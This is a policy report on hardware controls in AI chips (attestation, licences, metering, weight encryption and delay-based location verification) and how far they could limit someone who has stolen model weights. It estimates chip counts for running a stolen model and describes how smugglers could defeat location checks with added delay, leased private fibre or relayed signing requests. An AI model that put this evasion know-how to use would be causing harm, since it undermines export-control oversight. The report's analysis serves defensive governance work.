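# Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms in AI Chips for Governing Inference as Well as Training

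## Stolen model weights and the controls built into AI chips

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions in an AI chip, its firmware or attached security hardware that report or limit the chip's use. Researchers first proposed them mainly to enforce export controls and oversee the training of very large AI models. They may also be relevant after someone steals a trained model.

### Weights, training and inference

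A neural network turns an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the learned numbers used in those multiplications, and a large model has many billions of them. During training, a computer runs the network on an enormous amount of data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. During inference, the weights stay fixed and the network produces output, as when a chatbot answers a question.

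Training and inference both run on accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as a typical number for training a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability. Each developer at that level spends hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Training produces a set of files containing the model's weights. Anyone who copies these files has the model and needs only enough accelerators to hold the weights and run them at a useful speed.

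Regulators have mostly focused on training, which they measure in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and requires its provider to assess and mitigate risks and report incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until another order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that these regimes rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

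Better measurement would not close the stolen-weights gap, which is that oversight of training misses anyone who steals a trained model. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, reports the run, does every required safety test, and then has a copy of the weights stolen. The thief has done no training, and so has nothing to report. Even a thief who fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further, perhaps so that it stops refusing dangerous requests) can stay far below any threshold written for frontier training.

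Hardware controls could plausibly help against weight theft because a thief still needs chips to run the stolen model. O'Gara and colleagues argue for governing chips because data and algorithms are easy to copy and send around the world, while chips are physical objects from a handful of suppliers. Weights, like data and algorithms, are easy to copy. Since new chips take years to design and deploy, the controls would have to be in place before the theft they are meant to address. The case for them therefore does not depend on whether anyone has yet stolen a frontier model.

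### Keys, firmware and secure memory

A chip's report about itself is of little use unless a remote party has reason to believe it, and public-key cryptography provides that reason. The chip holds a private key, and anyone may hold the matching public key. Only the private key can produce a signature that the public key verifies, so a valid signature shows which key signed the message and that nobody has altered the message since.

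*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how Nvidia already fuses a unique Device Identity Key into the hardware of each graphics processing unit (GPU) and issues a certificate that marks the device as genuine. For governance, O'Gara and colleagues propose that each chip generate its own key pair, so that the private key never exists anywhere else, and that a registry hold the public key with a record of ownership. These schemes fail if the owner can read the private key, because a second chip with a copy of it could impersonate the first from another continent.

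Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. A device with Secure Boot runs only firmware signed by the manufacturer. According to Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), this is firmware's main security advantage over ordinary software, which an owner can easily replace. Checking the signature alone would still let an owner install an old version with a known flaw, because the manufacturer signed that version too. With rollback protection, the chip also compares the firmware's version number with a value in secure memory and does not run a version that is too old.

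Secure memory keeps its contents when the power is off, and ideally only one designated component can read or write it. Besides the version number, it can hold keys, licences and monotonic counters, which can only increase. If these counters reset when the chip lost power, an owner could erase the record of the chip's use by unplugging it.

### One attestation exchange

In attestation, a chip uses these parts to produce a statement of its identity and the software it is running, signed with a secret key it holds. The main commercial use is in cloud computing, where a customer wants this proof from a rented machine before sending it confidential data. An exchange with an Nvidia GPU runs roughly as follows.

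1. The GPU starts up with what Nvidia calls "a secure and measured boot". It checks the signature on its firmware and also measures the firmware, which means computing a short digital fingerprint that changes if the code changes.
2. The GPU mixes its fused secret with firmware measurements to derive an attestation key. Because the measurements enter into the key, modified firmware would yield a different one.
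3. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and the reply must contain it. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), which describes this step for encrypted virtual machines, gives the reason: without a fresh number, an attacker could replay an old report.
4. The GPU returns its measurements, with data that identify its firmware and driver, and signs the whole with the attestation key.
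5. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate, to establish that the signer is a real Nvidia device.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values for genuine firmware. Nvidia runs an online service for this. According to Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, engineers at Intel and Nvidia, the service fetches the reference values, checks the signatures and returns a signed result.
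7. The verifier acts on the result. In the system that *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware* describes, a key server hands over the key to an encrypted disk only if the measurements match. If anyone has changed a measured component, the disk stays locked.

Attestation has two shortcomings when weights are stolen. The GPU's report covers firmware and driver but does not identify the model later loaded into memory. The exchange also does not compel an owner to take part, so a thief with private chips can run the weights without a verifier. A mechanism meant to constrain the thief must therefore add to attestation either a duty to report or a penalty built into the hardware for failing to report.

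### Four ways to use these parts

Ansari counts 20 hardware-level mechanisms for governing AI. Four bear most directly on a stolen model.

Delay-based location verification checks where a chip is by having servers at known places send it a challenge and time its signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a short delay limits how far away the chip can be.

A usage meter is a tamper-resistant counter that records how much a chip has computed, for how long, or in what pattern. Accelerators already count operations and memory traffic to help programmers find faults, but O'Gara and colleagues note that users can reset those counters. A meter for regulators would have to prevent users from resetting it.

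An offline licence is a signed permission, loaded into the chip, that allows a set amount or period of use. Without one, the chip stops or slows down. A workload licence depends instead on what the chip runs, such as a particular program or model.

Weight encryption makes a model unreadable except on approved chips. It relies on confidential computing, which uses hardware isolation to keep data and weights encrypted except inside a processor that has attested its state. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a current version that protects the weights on the main processor, in GPU memory and on the links between them.

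These controls are at very different stages of development. Nvidia already sells confidential computing. Ansari classifies on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) similarly finds that enforcement mechanisms in general remain mostly policy proposals rather than designs an engineer could build.

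### Where the idea came from

The idea of enforcing chip policy by remote authorisation is a few years older than the main papers on it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites work from 2020 and 2021 in connection with "digitized" export controls. *Secure, Governable Chips*, published in January 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave a fuller account of what it called on-chip governance mechanisms. It proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless the chip had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. CNAS argued that much of the technology was already widely used, for example in the iPhone, where on-chip mechanisms stop the installation of unauthorised apps. It estimated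 that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough.

CNAS's first intended use was export control. Smugglers were already moving AI chips, and a chip that stopped working without a licence would be worth less to them. The plan later extended to overseeing training, by letting developers prove to a regulator or treaty partner how much computation a training run had used. Ten days after CNAS, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* by Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales and colleagues. According to the copy of RAND's page in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the subtitle refers to technical solutions to "exempt" items in two export-control categories for chips, and the abstract discusses policy objectives related to export control. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip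 Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (April 2024) worked out a simple licence that a firmware update could deliver. Its stated purpose was to prevent unregulated frontier training.

These origins matter because a control designed around training can deliberately leave inference unrestricted. O'Gara and colleagues discuss a cap on the number of accelerators that can exchange data at high speed, and count it as an advantage that the cap would not affect smaller training jobs or inference. Someone with stolen weights could therefore still run the model, provided it needed no more connected accelerators than the cap allows. The early work did give inference some attention. CNAS wrote about agreements on the deployment of models as well as their training, and O'Gara and colleagues mention encrypted links between chips as a protection against the theft of weights.

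Researchers have also questioned the whole approach. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that remote enforcement has significant downsides and may be justified only where the expected harm is extremely high. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which the US National Security Agency hoped would give government agencies access to voice communications. Objections about privacy and technical weaknesses kept it from wide adoption. CNAS responds that its scheme needs no secret monitoring or back door, since a chip's owner would knowingly make claims that another party can check.

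### Four conditions for stopping a thief

A mechanism can work exactly as designed and still make no difference to a stolen model. To make one, it has to meet four conditions:

1. It is present on the chip that runs the stolen model.
2. It observes or limits something that matters when stolen weights run.
3. It survives the chip's owner.
4. Someone acts on what it shows.

A thief will prefer an uncovered chip, meaning one on which the mechanism is missing or not working. Petrie and Aarne estimate that integrated hardware changes would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older accelerators from frontier development. They allow one to four years to get the changes into all leading designs, plus 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to fall out of use at the frontier. Even this looks optimistic for stolen weights, because the estimate treats an old chip as displaced once it is no longer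 useful for developing frontier models, and a chip too slow for that may still be fast enough to run one. Firmware updates could reach existing chips sooner, but they would rely on whatever security those chips already have.

A location check detects only where a chip is. It can expose a chip in a forbidden country, but it will pass a chip in a permitted country even if that chip is running a stolen model.

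Protecting these controls from the chip's owner is harder than ordinary chip security. In cloud computing, the hardware protects a customer from outsiders and from the cloud company. Here it must resist an owner who can take the chip apart, and O'Gara and colleagues say that existing secure hardware was not designed for that. They adopt a scale from CNAS that runs from attackers who spend little and fear discovery, through those who spend heavily but want to stay hidden, to those who spend heavily and don't care about being discovered. A state that has stolen a frontier model and runs it on its own premises could well be in the last group.

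This affects how much protection is enough. Ansari argues for tamper-evident hardware, on which interference leaves traces, and compares it with the verification work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. That standard is reasonable between treaty parties who admit each other's inspectors, but a thief will not let inspectors in. Petrie and Aarne accept tamper evidence for verification, but for guarantees about future use they want an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker can bypass the controls.

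As for the last condition, a report that a chip has turned up in the wrong country has no effect until an exporter or a government acts on it. With licences, the provider can act directly by declining to issue the next one, but it still has to know which chips to refuse.

Weight encryption is the exception to the first condition, because it protects the model before the theft and doesn't require the thief's chips to have any special function. If the copied files are encrypted and only approved processors receive the key, the files are useless on other chips. The developer must therefore ensure that its own chips and key servers never release a readable copy. If a thief does get readable weights, the only remaining protection is the controls on the thief's own chips.

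## How much hardware a stolen model needs

The power of any control on chips depends on how many chips a thief needs to run the stolen model. For a rough estimate, take a model that has 1 trillion parameters (also called weights) and uses 50 billion of them to produce each token. A token is the word or piece of a word that a language model reads or writes at each step.

Models of this size are already public. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that the company's open-weight model, which anyone can download, has 1.05 trillion parameters, 52 billion of them active. The leading closed developers do not publish their models' sizes, so a stolen model could be smaller or several times larger. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* includes one Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters and another with 320 billion that scores higher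 on a general index than the preview version of Large 4.

The gap between total and active parameters comes from a design called mixture of experts. Large 4 contains 128 sub-networks, or experts, and according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, only four of them, plus one shared expert, process each token. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be loaded.

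### Memory

At one byte per parameter, the example's weights take up 1 TB, or 1,000 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so holding the weights takes at least 13 of them. Servers usually contain eight chips, so the practical number is 16. The H200, a later version, has 141 GB, so eight can hold the weights with 128 GB to spare.

Weights don't have to take up one byte each. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which loses some accuracy. At 16 bits the example would need 2 TB, and at four bits about half a terabyte. Large 4's official versions are slightly larger than these round numbers. Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) reports over 1 TB at eight bits and about 610 GB at four. According to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*, Mistral asks for four of Nvidia's newer B200 or B300 chips to run the four-bit version.

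Volunteers have compressed the model much further, to about 298 GB. Spider's Web also reports that staff at Hugging Face, the site that hosts the weights, ran Large 4 on a single Apple desktop computer with 512 GB of memory. It produced about 15 tokens per second, or 1.3 million tokens (roughly a million English words) a day. The official four-bit file would not fit in that machine, so the staff must have used one of the more heavily compressed versions. Lautier notes that nobody has published a measurement of how much such compression reduces quality.

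There is some evidence that milder compression worsens performance on long inputs. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a guide to running Mistral's previous large model, recommends the eight-bit version on eight H200s for long inputs, because the four-bit version did worse on texts above 64,000 tokens. Many uses never reach that length. According to NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, the four-bit version also runs on older hardware, either a single server of H100s or one of A100s, the generation before.

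A running model needs the leftover memory to store some intermediate results for every token it has read or written in a conversation, so that it does not have to compute them again. This store, the KV cache, grows with the length of each conversation and the number running at once. Its size per token varies several-fold between model designs. At 100 kilobytes per token, the 128 GB left on eight H200s would hold about 1.3 million tokens, enough for 13 conversations of 100,000 tokens each. The 280 GB left on the 16 H100s would hold about twice as many. A thief can therefore run one copy on eight chips, but can't serve many people with it.

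### Computation

To produce a token, the network multiplies each active weight by a number and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations per weight, which gives the usual rule for inference:

FLOP per token = 2 × active parameters

For the example, this is 2 × 50 billion, or 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Training takes three times as much computation per token, because each forward pass is followed by a backward pass, which calculates how every weight should change and takes about four operations per weight. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses the resulting formula, C = 6ND, where C is the total computation, N is the number of parameters (only the active ones in a mixture of experts) and D is the number of training tokens.

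A very large training run might use 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about 40 per cent of an H100's nominal peak for 16-bit arithmetic, it does about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days. Finishing the run in that time would take about 145,000 chips.

This run is larger than the example model would need. It is nearly eight times the estimate for GPT-5 that Rahman cites, and with 50 billion active parameters it would be enough for 1.7 quadrillion training tokens, far more text than any developer is known to have used. A developer using that much computation would probably train a model with more active parameters, or put much of the computation into reinforcement learning, where a model generates and learns from its own attempts at tasks. Training the example model on 30 trillion tokens would take only 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 2,600 chips for 100 days. That is close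 to the 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips that Mistral used to train Large 4, according to IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026).

In both cases, running one copy of the model takes far fewer chips than training it. Mistral trained Large 4 on almost a thousand times as many chips as it specifies for running the four-bit version. Even if the 145,000-chip run produced a model ten times the size of the example, one copy at a byte per parameter would fit on 160 H100s, about a thousandth of the number used to train it.

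### What a real service uses

Running a stolen model requires at least enough hardware for a single copy. For a service with millions of users, the best public figures come from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that disclosed a day's traffic for its V3 and R1 models in February 2025. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces them. Over 24 hours, the service used 226.75 servers on average and 278 at peak. Each server had eight H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, so the service used about 1,800 chips on average and 2,200 at peak. It took in 608 billion tokens and produced 168 billion. For 342 billion of the input tokens, it could reuse stored results and skip most of the computation.

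The FLOP rule fits these figures reasonably well. Both models have 37 billion active parameters, so each token takes 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. Multiplying by the 434 billion tokens that needed fresh computation, then dividing by the number of chips and the seconds in a day, gives about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip. This is half the rate assumed above for training. The rate can be lower for inference because a live service has quiet hours and chips often sit idle while data arrives from memory.

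Outsiders have come close to matching DeepSeek's efficiency, which supports the company's numbers. SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that SGLang, a program for running models, reached 22,300 output tokens per second per eight-chip server on 96 H100s.

With 50 billion active parameters instead of 37 billion, the example model would need about 2,500 chips to serve DeepSeek's traffic. *DeepSeek Open Infra* (Srivathsun, 2025) reports that DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, so a popular service can occupy about as many chips as an efficient training run.

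### Why inference splits into small sites

In ordinary training, all the chips work on one set of weights. Each group of chips processes different data, and after every step the groups must combine their adjustments before any of them can continue. For the example model, a full set of adjustments takes up 1 TB at one byte each. Sending it over a 100-megabit-per-second internet connection would take 22 hours, whereas a training step normally takes seconds or minutes. Developers therefore put thousands of chips in one place and connect them with links thousands of times faster.

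Separate copies of a finished model do not need to exchange data with each other. Each answers its own requests, and only text goes in and out. At DeepSeek's rate, a 16-chip site would need about 2 megabits per second for all its traffic, which a home connection can carry. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, therefore expects growth in inference to reduce the need for single large data centres and make it harder for governments to track frontier models by watching the largest sites.

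The chips running a single copy do need fast links to each other, because they exchange intermediate results for every token. The caps on fast connections between chips that O'Gara and colleagues discuss could therefore have some effect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests pods of roughly a hundred chips, with links to the outside slow enough to make large training take perhaps 100 times longer. One such pod would fit six 16-chip copies of the example model. Blocking the model at one byte per parameter would require pods of fewer than eight H200s, and the thief could respond by using a four-bit version. Such a cap would also stop legitimate customers from running large models.

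Small sites are less efficient. A chip spends much of its time reading weights from memory, and when it handles many requests together, it can use each reading for all of them. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that mixture-of-experts models benefit less from this when there are few requests, because different requests use different experts and the chip ends up reading most of the model anyway. These models need many more simultaneous users, and more chips per copy, to run efficiently, which is why SGLang's developers joined 96 chips together. A commercial benchmark, *NVIDIA H20 (8x)* (2025), ran a DeepSeek model on one server of eight H20s, a weaker chip made for China. The server produced 38 tokens per second for a single request and 865 when it handled 64 together. The higher figure is about a twenty-fifth of what SGLang got from each server, although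 much of the difference must come from the weaker chips.

Developers can split training too, but at a much higher price. Rahman modelled sites that each had at most 16 H100s' worth of computing power and were joined by 100-megabit connections. Each site trains alone for a number of steps, then sends a heavily compressed update. In the simulation, 34 sites with $31 million of hardware could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, at about three times the cost of doing it in one place. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP took 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion, and the resulting model would only match one from a well-planned central run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

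Rahman took the 16-chip limit from the strictest proposal he found, a 2025 plan by Scher and colleagues for an international agreement that would require owners to register any larger cluster. One copy of the example model running on 16 H100s is exactly at that limit. On eight H200s, which have the same computing power per chip as H100s but more memory, it uses half the limit. Rahman recommends that registration rules also count memory. His concern is hidden training, but a memory limit would also suit stolen weights better, because a single copy mostly needs memory.

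### Three scales of use

The number of chips a thief needs varies by a factor of a thousand or more, depending on what they want to do with the model. The table assumes H100-class chips and a cost of about $50,000 per chip, including servers and networking. That cost is calculated from Rahman's totals for H100 clusters.

| Use of the example model | Chips | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, for study or targeted operations | 8 to 16 | under $1 million |
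| A national service with DeepSeek's traffic of February 2025 | about 2,500 | about $125 million |
| One million agents working without pause | about 27,000 | about $1.4 billion |
| For comparison: a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | about 145,000 for 100 days | about $7 billion |

An intelligence service might want a single copy of the model to study how it works, remove its refusals, or use it to find flaws in a particular target's software. One or two servers could run it, and a desktop computer without a data-centre AI chip could slowly run a heavily compressed version. Controls on chips can't realistically prevent this. If they covered 99.9 per cent of a million chips, the remaining thousand could still run more than 60 copies. Only a measure that keeps the thief from getting readable weights would help.

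**A national service.** The thief offers the model to the public, or to a country's companies and ministries. DeepSeek's service produced 168 billion tokens in a day, enough to give 100 million people 1,680 tokens each, or a little over 1,200 words. A service today would probably need several times as many chips, because people now give models long tasks as well as short questions. The usual ways of overseeing a deployed model would not help much against a government that runs the service itself. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 mechanisms for governing inference and found none adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model. Restricting the supply of chips is more promising, but a few thousand chips is a small number for a state, and losing some would make the service slower or smaller without ending it.

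**Very many agents.** The most demanding use is running the model as a large workforce of agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, for example in weapons or AI research. DeepSeek gave each user 20 to 22 tokens per second, so its average output corresponds to about 90,000 simultaneous streams of text, or 50 per chip. For the example model, the figure is about 37 per chip, so a million agents would need 27,000 chips. The 145,000 chips of the large training run could support more than 5 million. Ord quotes a similar estimate from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chips used to train a frontier model could then run "millions" of copies of it. These figures probably overstate how many agents a thief could run, since agents tend to keep more text in working memory than DeepSeek's average of about 5,000 tokens, so fewer fit on each chip.

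Controls could matter most for this workforce, because its size depends on the number of chips. A thief who can get only a tenth of the chips can run only about a tenth of the agents. Ord adds that stolen weights would lose value if models came to rely on much more computation per task. With 100 times as much inference per task, the same chips could do only 1 per cent as many tasks, and anyone using the model at scale would spend far more on running it than its developer spent on training it. But if 1 per cent of a million chips escaped control, those 10,000 chips could still run 370,000 agents, or four services the size of DeepSeek's. The effect of controls on the larger uses therefore depends heavily on how many uncovered chips a state already has.

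## Location verification

Smuggling is one way for a state to get chips that no control covers. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each chip matched an H100, together they could run the example model in about 180 services the size of DeepSeek's. Location verification is meant to expose such diversion, which is the movement of an exported chip to a place or user that its export authorisation does not allow.

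### Timing a signed reply

The most developed proposal is in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It relies on landmarks, which are servers at known places.

1. A landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and notes the time.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark notes when the reply arrives and checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip.
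4. The landmark converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
5. The verifier looks at whether a circle of that radius reaches a forbidden country.

The signal has to travel out and back, so the conversion is:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds (ms), the signal travelled for at most 5 ms each way, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away by fibre. At the vacuum speed of about 300,000 km per second, which no signal can exceed, the limit is 1,500 km.

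The landmark times the exchange with its own clock, so the owner gains nothing by tampering with the chip's clock. The time the chip takes to compute its signature counts as travel time, so each millisecond of it adds 100 km to the fibre limit.

A chip licensed for Malaysia could be checked from a landmark in Kuala Lumpur. Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is about 1,900 km away. A reply from there would take at least 19 ms by fibre and nearly 13 ms even at the speed of light in a vacuum. A reply within 10 ms therefore proves that the chip is not in China, but not that it is in Malaysia, because Singapore, southern Thailand and much of Sumatra are also within 1,000 km. This uncertainty may not matter for export controls aimed at China.

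Malaysia is an easy case because it is far from the Chinese mainland. Taipei is only about 180 km away from the mainland, so a landmark there would have to receive the reply in less than 1.8 ms, including the time for signing. A second design document, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips* and based on the IAPS study, therefore calls for especially dense landmarks around Taiwan and South Korea. For data centres close to a border, it suggests adding satellite positioning with authenticated signals.

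### Why a slow reply can't clear a chip

An owner can easily delay a reply by holding it back or sending it through a virtual private network (VPN), which passes traffic through another computer. The added delay widens the circle of possible locations, but the circle still contains the chip's true position. A smuggler in Shenzhen could therefore add enough delay for the circle to cover the whole Earth, but could not use delay to prove that the chip is in Malaysia.

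This protection depends on treating a slow reply as a failure. IAPS recommends a hard time limit. If the chip takes longer to reply, the verifier cannot rule out a forbidden location and has reason to investigate. A system that instead estimates the chip's most likely position is easier to fool. IAPS cites experiments from 2010 in which Gill and colleagues added delays to shift a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection.

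Even a chip that is where its owner says it is can fail verification, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. In an example from IAPS, data sent from Moscow to New York passed through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki and travelled 11,050 km instead of about 7,500. IAPS also measured an average round trip of 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart.

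Choosing which signal speed to assume is therefore a compromise. IAPS gives the example of a chip in Tokyo and a landmark in Osaka, with a measured one-way time of 4.665 ms. Assuming fibre speed, the chip is within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. Assuming vacuum speed, the limit grows to about 1,400 km. That includes Shanghai, roughly 1,360 km from Osaka, so the same honest chip would fail. IAPS thinks more than half of honest chips could fail under the vacuum limit. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem in this case, which is why the number and placement of landmarks matter.

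Some designs assume that signals travel more slowly than light in fibre, because ordinary traffic does. In the second design document, landmarks time signals to one another and fit a curve that about 95 per cent of the measurements fall within. This gives tighter estimates, but an owner with an unusually fast connection can make a chip seem closer than it is. IAPS's main worry with this approach is dark fibre, unused cable that a customer can lease as a private line.

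IAPS gives 24.24 ms as the one-way time for ordinary traffic between Shanghai and the Osaka landmark, which puts the chip within 4,848 km of Osaka at the maximum speed in fibre, 200 km per ms. A perfectly straight private fibre could cut the time to 6.8 ms. A verifier that assumed a typical speed of 100 km per ms would then place the chip within 680 km and wrongly rule out China. At the maximum speed, the limit would be 1,360 km, which still reaches Shanghai. To beat that limit, the smuggler would need radio or laser links, which IAPS considers plausible for a determined adversary but much harder than leasing fibre.

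It is therefore safest to assume vacuum speed against a state wherever landmarks are close enough to make this workable, as they could be in Malaysia. An honest chip near Kuala Lumpur has almost 13 ms to reply, and one in Singapore, about 300 km away, could in principle reply in 3 ms.

### Several landmarks and repeated checks

With several landmarks, the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. This can distinguish between neighbouring countries when a single landmark could not. According to the second design document, researchers have used 80 landmarks in Europe to locate computers to within about 100 km, and 450 in the United States to achieve similar precision. These experiments did not involve an owner with a state's resources, and anyone adopting the method for chips would have to test it in the countries where smuggling happens.

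More landmarks also help if an attacker takes one over. A captured landmark could report a false, very short delay, allowing a chip thousands of kilometres away to pass verification. IAPS cites research in which controlling a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated position by about 700 km. Landmarks inside China would give better measurements of chips there, but Chinese agencies could get physical access to those landmarks.

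Each landmark should also measure the round-trip time more than once. Congestion can only lengthen a round trip, so the shortest of several gives the best estimate. The second design document proposes taking about 20 measurements per landmark, repeated over hours or days, and investigating only if suspicious readings persist.

### The key has to stay on the chip

These calculations locate whichever device signed the reply, so a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur with a copied private key could answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, try to avoid this by identifying a GPU from small physical differences in its behaviour instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognised the same GPU with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests. How hard it is to extract a key is a separate question, which matters most when the chip's owner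 is a state.

An operator can also cheat without extracting anything. The server's ordinary processor normally sends and receives internet messages for the GPU. If the landmark times only the server's replies and requests the GPU's signature separately, the server can stay in Malaysia and forward the signing request to a GPU in China. The timed reply must therefore contain the GPU's signature. The second design document identifies this danger and requires that the processor be unable to copy the GPU's credentials or use them remotely.

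### Other ways to find a chip

Satellite navigation is far more precise than timing, but it is poorly suited to data centres. The signals often don't get through the walls, and an attacker can imitate them to make the receiver calculate a false position. IAPS cites a demonstration that fooled a GPS receiver with about $200 of equipment.

Network-based methods locate a computer from nearby mobile-phone masts and wifi routers, or by looking up its internet address in a database. The address is especially easy to disguise. In October 2026 the security company Lava found 32 of Nvidia's recent B300 chips at addresses that databases place in China. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports that Lava warned this was "not definitive", because a VPN could route traffic through China while the hardware was elsewhere. A VPN can equally well make chips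 in China appear to be elsewhere.

A physical inspection can establish where a chip is if the inspector sees the chip and checks its identity. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) considers inspections effective but too labour-intensive for routine use, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. Video tours cost less, but the owner can stage them or use AI to fake the footage. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, since an owner who knows the date can move the evidence first.

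The cheapest method is to ask owners to declare where their chips are. An established company with a lot to lose will probably answer truthfully, but a front company set up for smuggling would sign any declaration the exporter asked for, true or not. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, on the usual pattern, in which a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, then relabels them and ships them to China.

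| Method | Typical precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Timed, signed replies | about 10 to 1,000 km | depends on nearby landmarks and a secret key |
| GPS | about 3 to 100 m | weak indoors and cheap to fake |
| Phone masts and wifi | about 50 to 500 m | relies on insecure networks |
| On-site inspection | exact, on the day of the visit | slow and expensive |
| Owner's declaration | whatever the owner states | worthless if the owner lies |

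Location verification can also check that a group of machines stays together. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes neighbouring systems that regularly confirm one another's presence. This method reveals less about the customer than tracking does. It would raise suspicion if a smuggler moved only some of the machines, but not if the whole group were moved at once.

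### Cost and trials

IAPS estimated that delay-based verification would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It expected to need at most a few dozen landmarks, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to maintain. At the top of those ranges, 36 landmarks would cost $810,000 over three years. IAPS called its server cost estimates extremely tentative, and they exclude the staff needed to investigate suspicious chips.

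Transformer reports a later, much higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. This is still small compared with the cost of the hardware involved, equaling the price of 50 to 250 installed H100s at the $50,000 per chip used earlier. The cost of landmarks is therefore unlikely to decide whether a government adopts the method.

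Transformer reports a successful demonstration with H100s that used ordinary servers rented from Google's cloud service as landmarks, and *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) also refers to demonstrations on that chip. These demonstrations suggest that existing hardware can sign and return the messages. They are much weaker evidence that the method works against smugglers, because a test with a cooperative owner does not show whether someone could defeat it with private fibre or a stolen key.

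In 2026, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the costs and benefits of timed replies and physical inspections. It found timed replies more cost-effective, but concluded that the best system would probably combine them with a small number of inspections. Once the landmarks exist, checking another thousand chips costs very little, whereas every inspection requires someone to travel to a site. However, an inspector, unlike the landmarks, can find out why a chip has stopped replying. Avellar likewise suggests using timed replies as a first check and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

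### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has built a related free service called Fleet Intelligence, which began as an optional product for data-centre operators who want to monitor large numbers of GPUs. The operator installs an open-source software agent on each server. The agent collects data on temperature, power, use and faults and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service, but it cannot change the server's settings.

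The service also checks each GPU's identity and firmware through the kind of attestation exchange described earlier, either daily or on request. These checks work on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. For the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, Fleet Intelligence provides monitoring without attestation.

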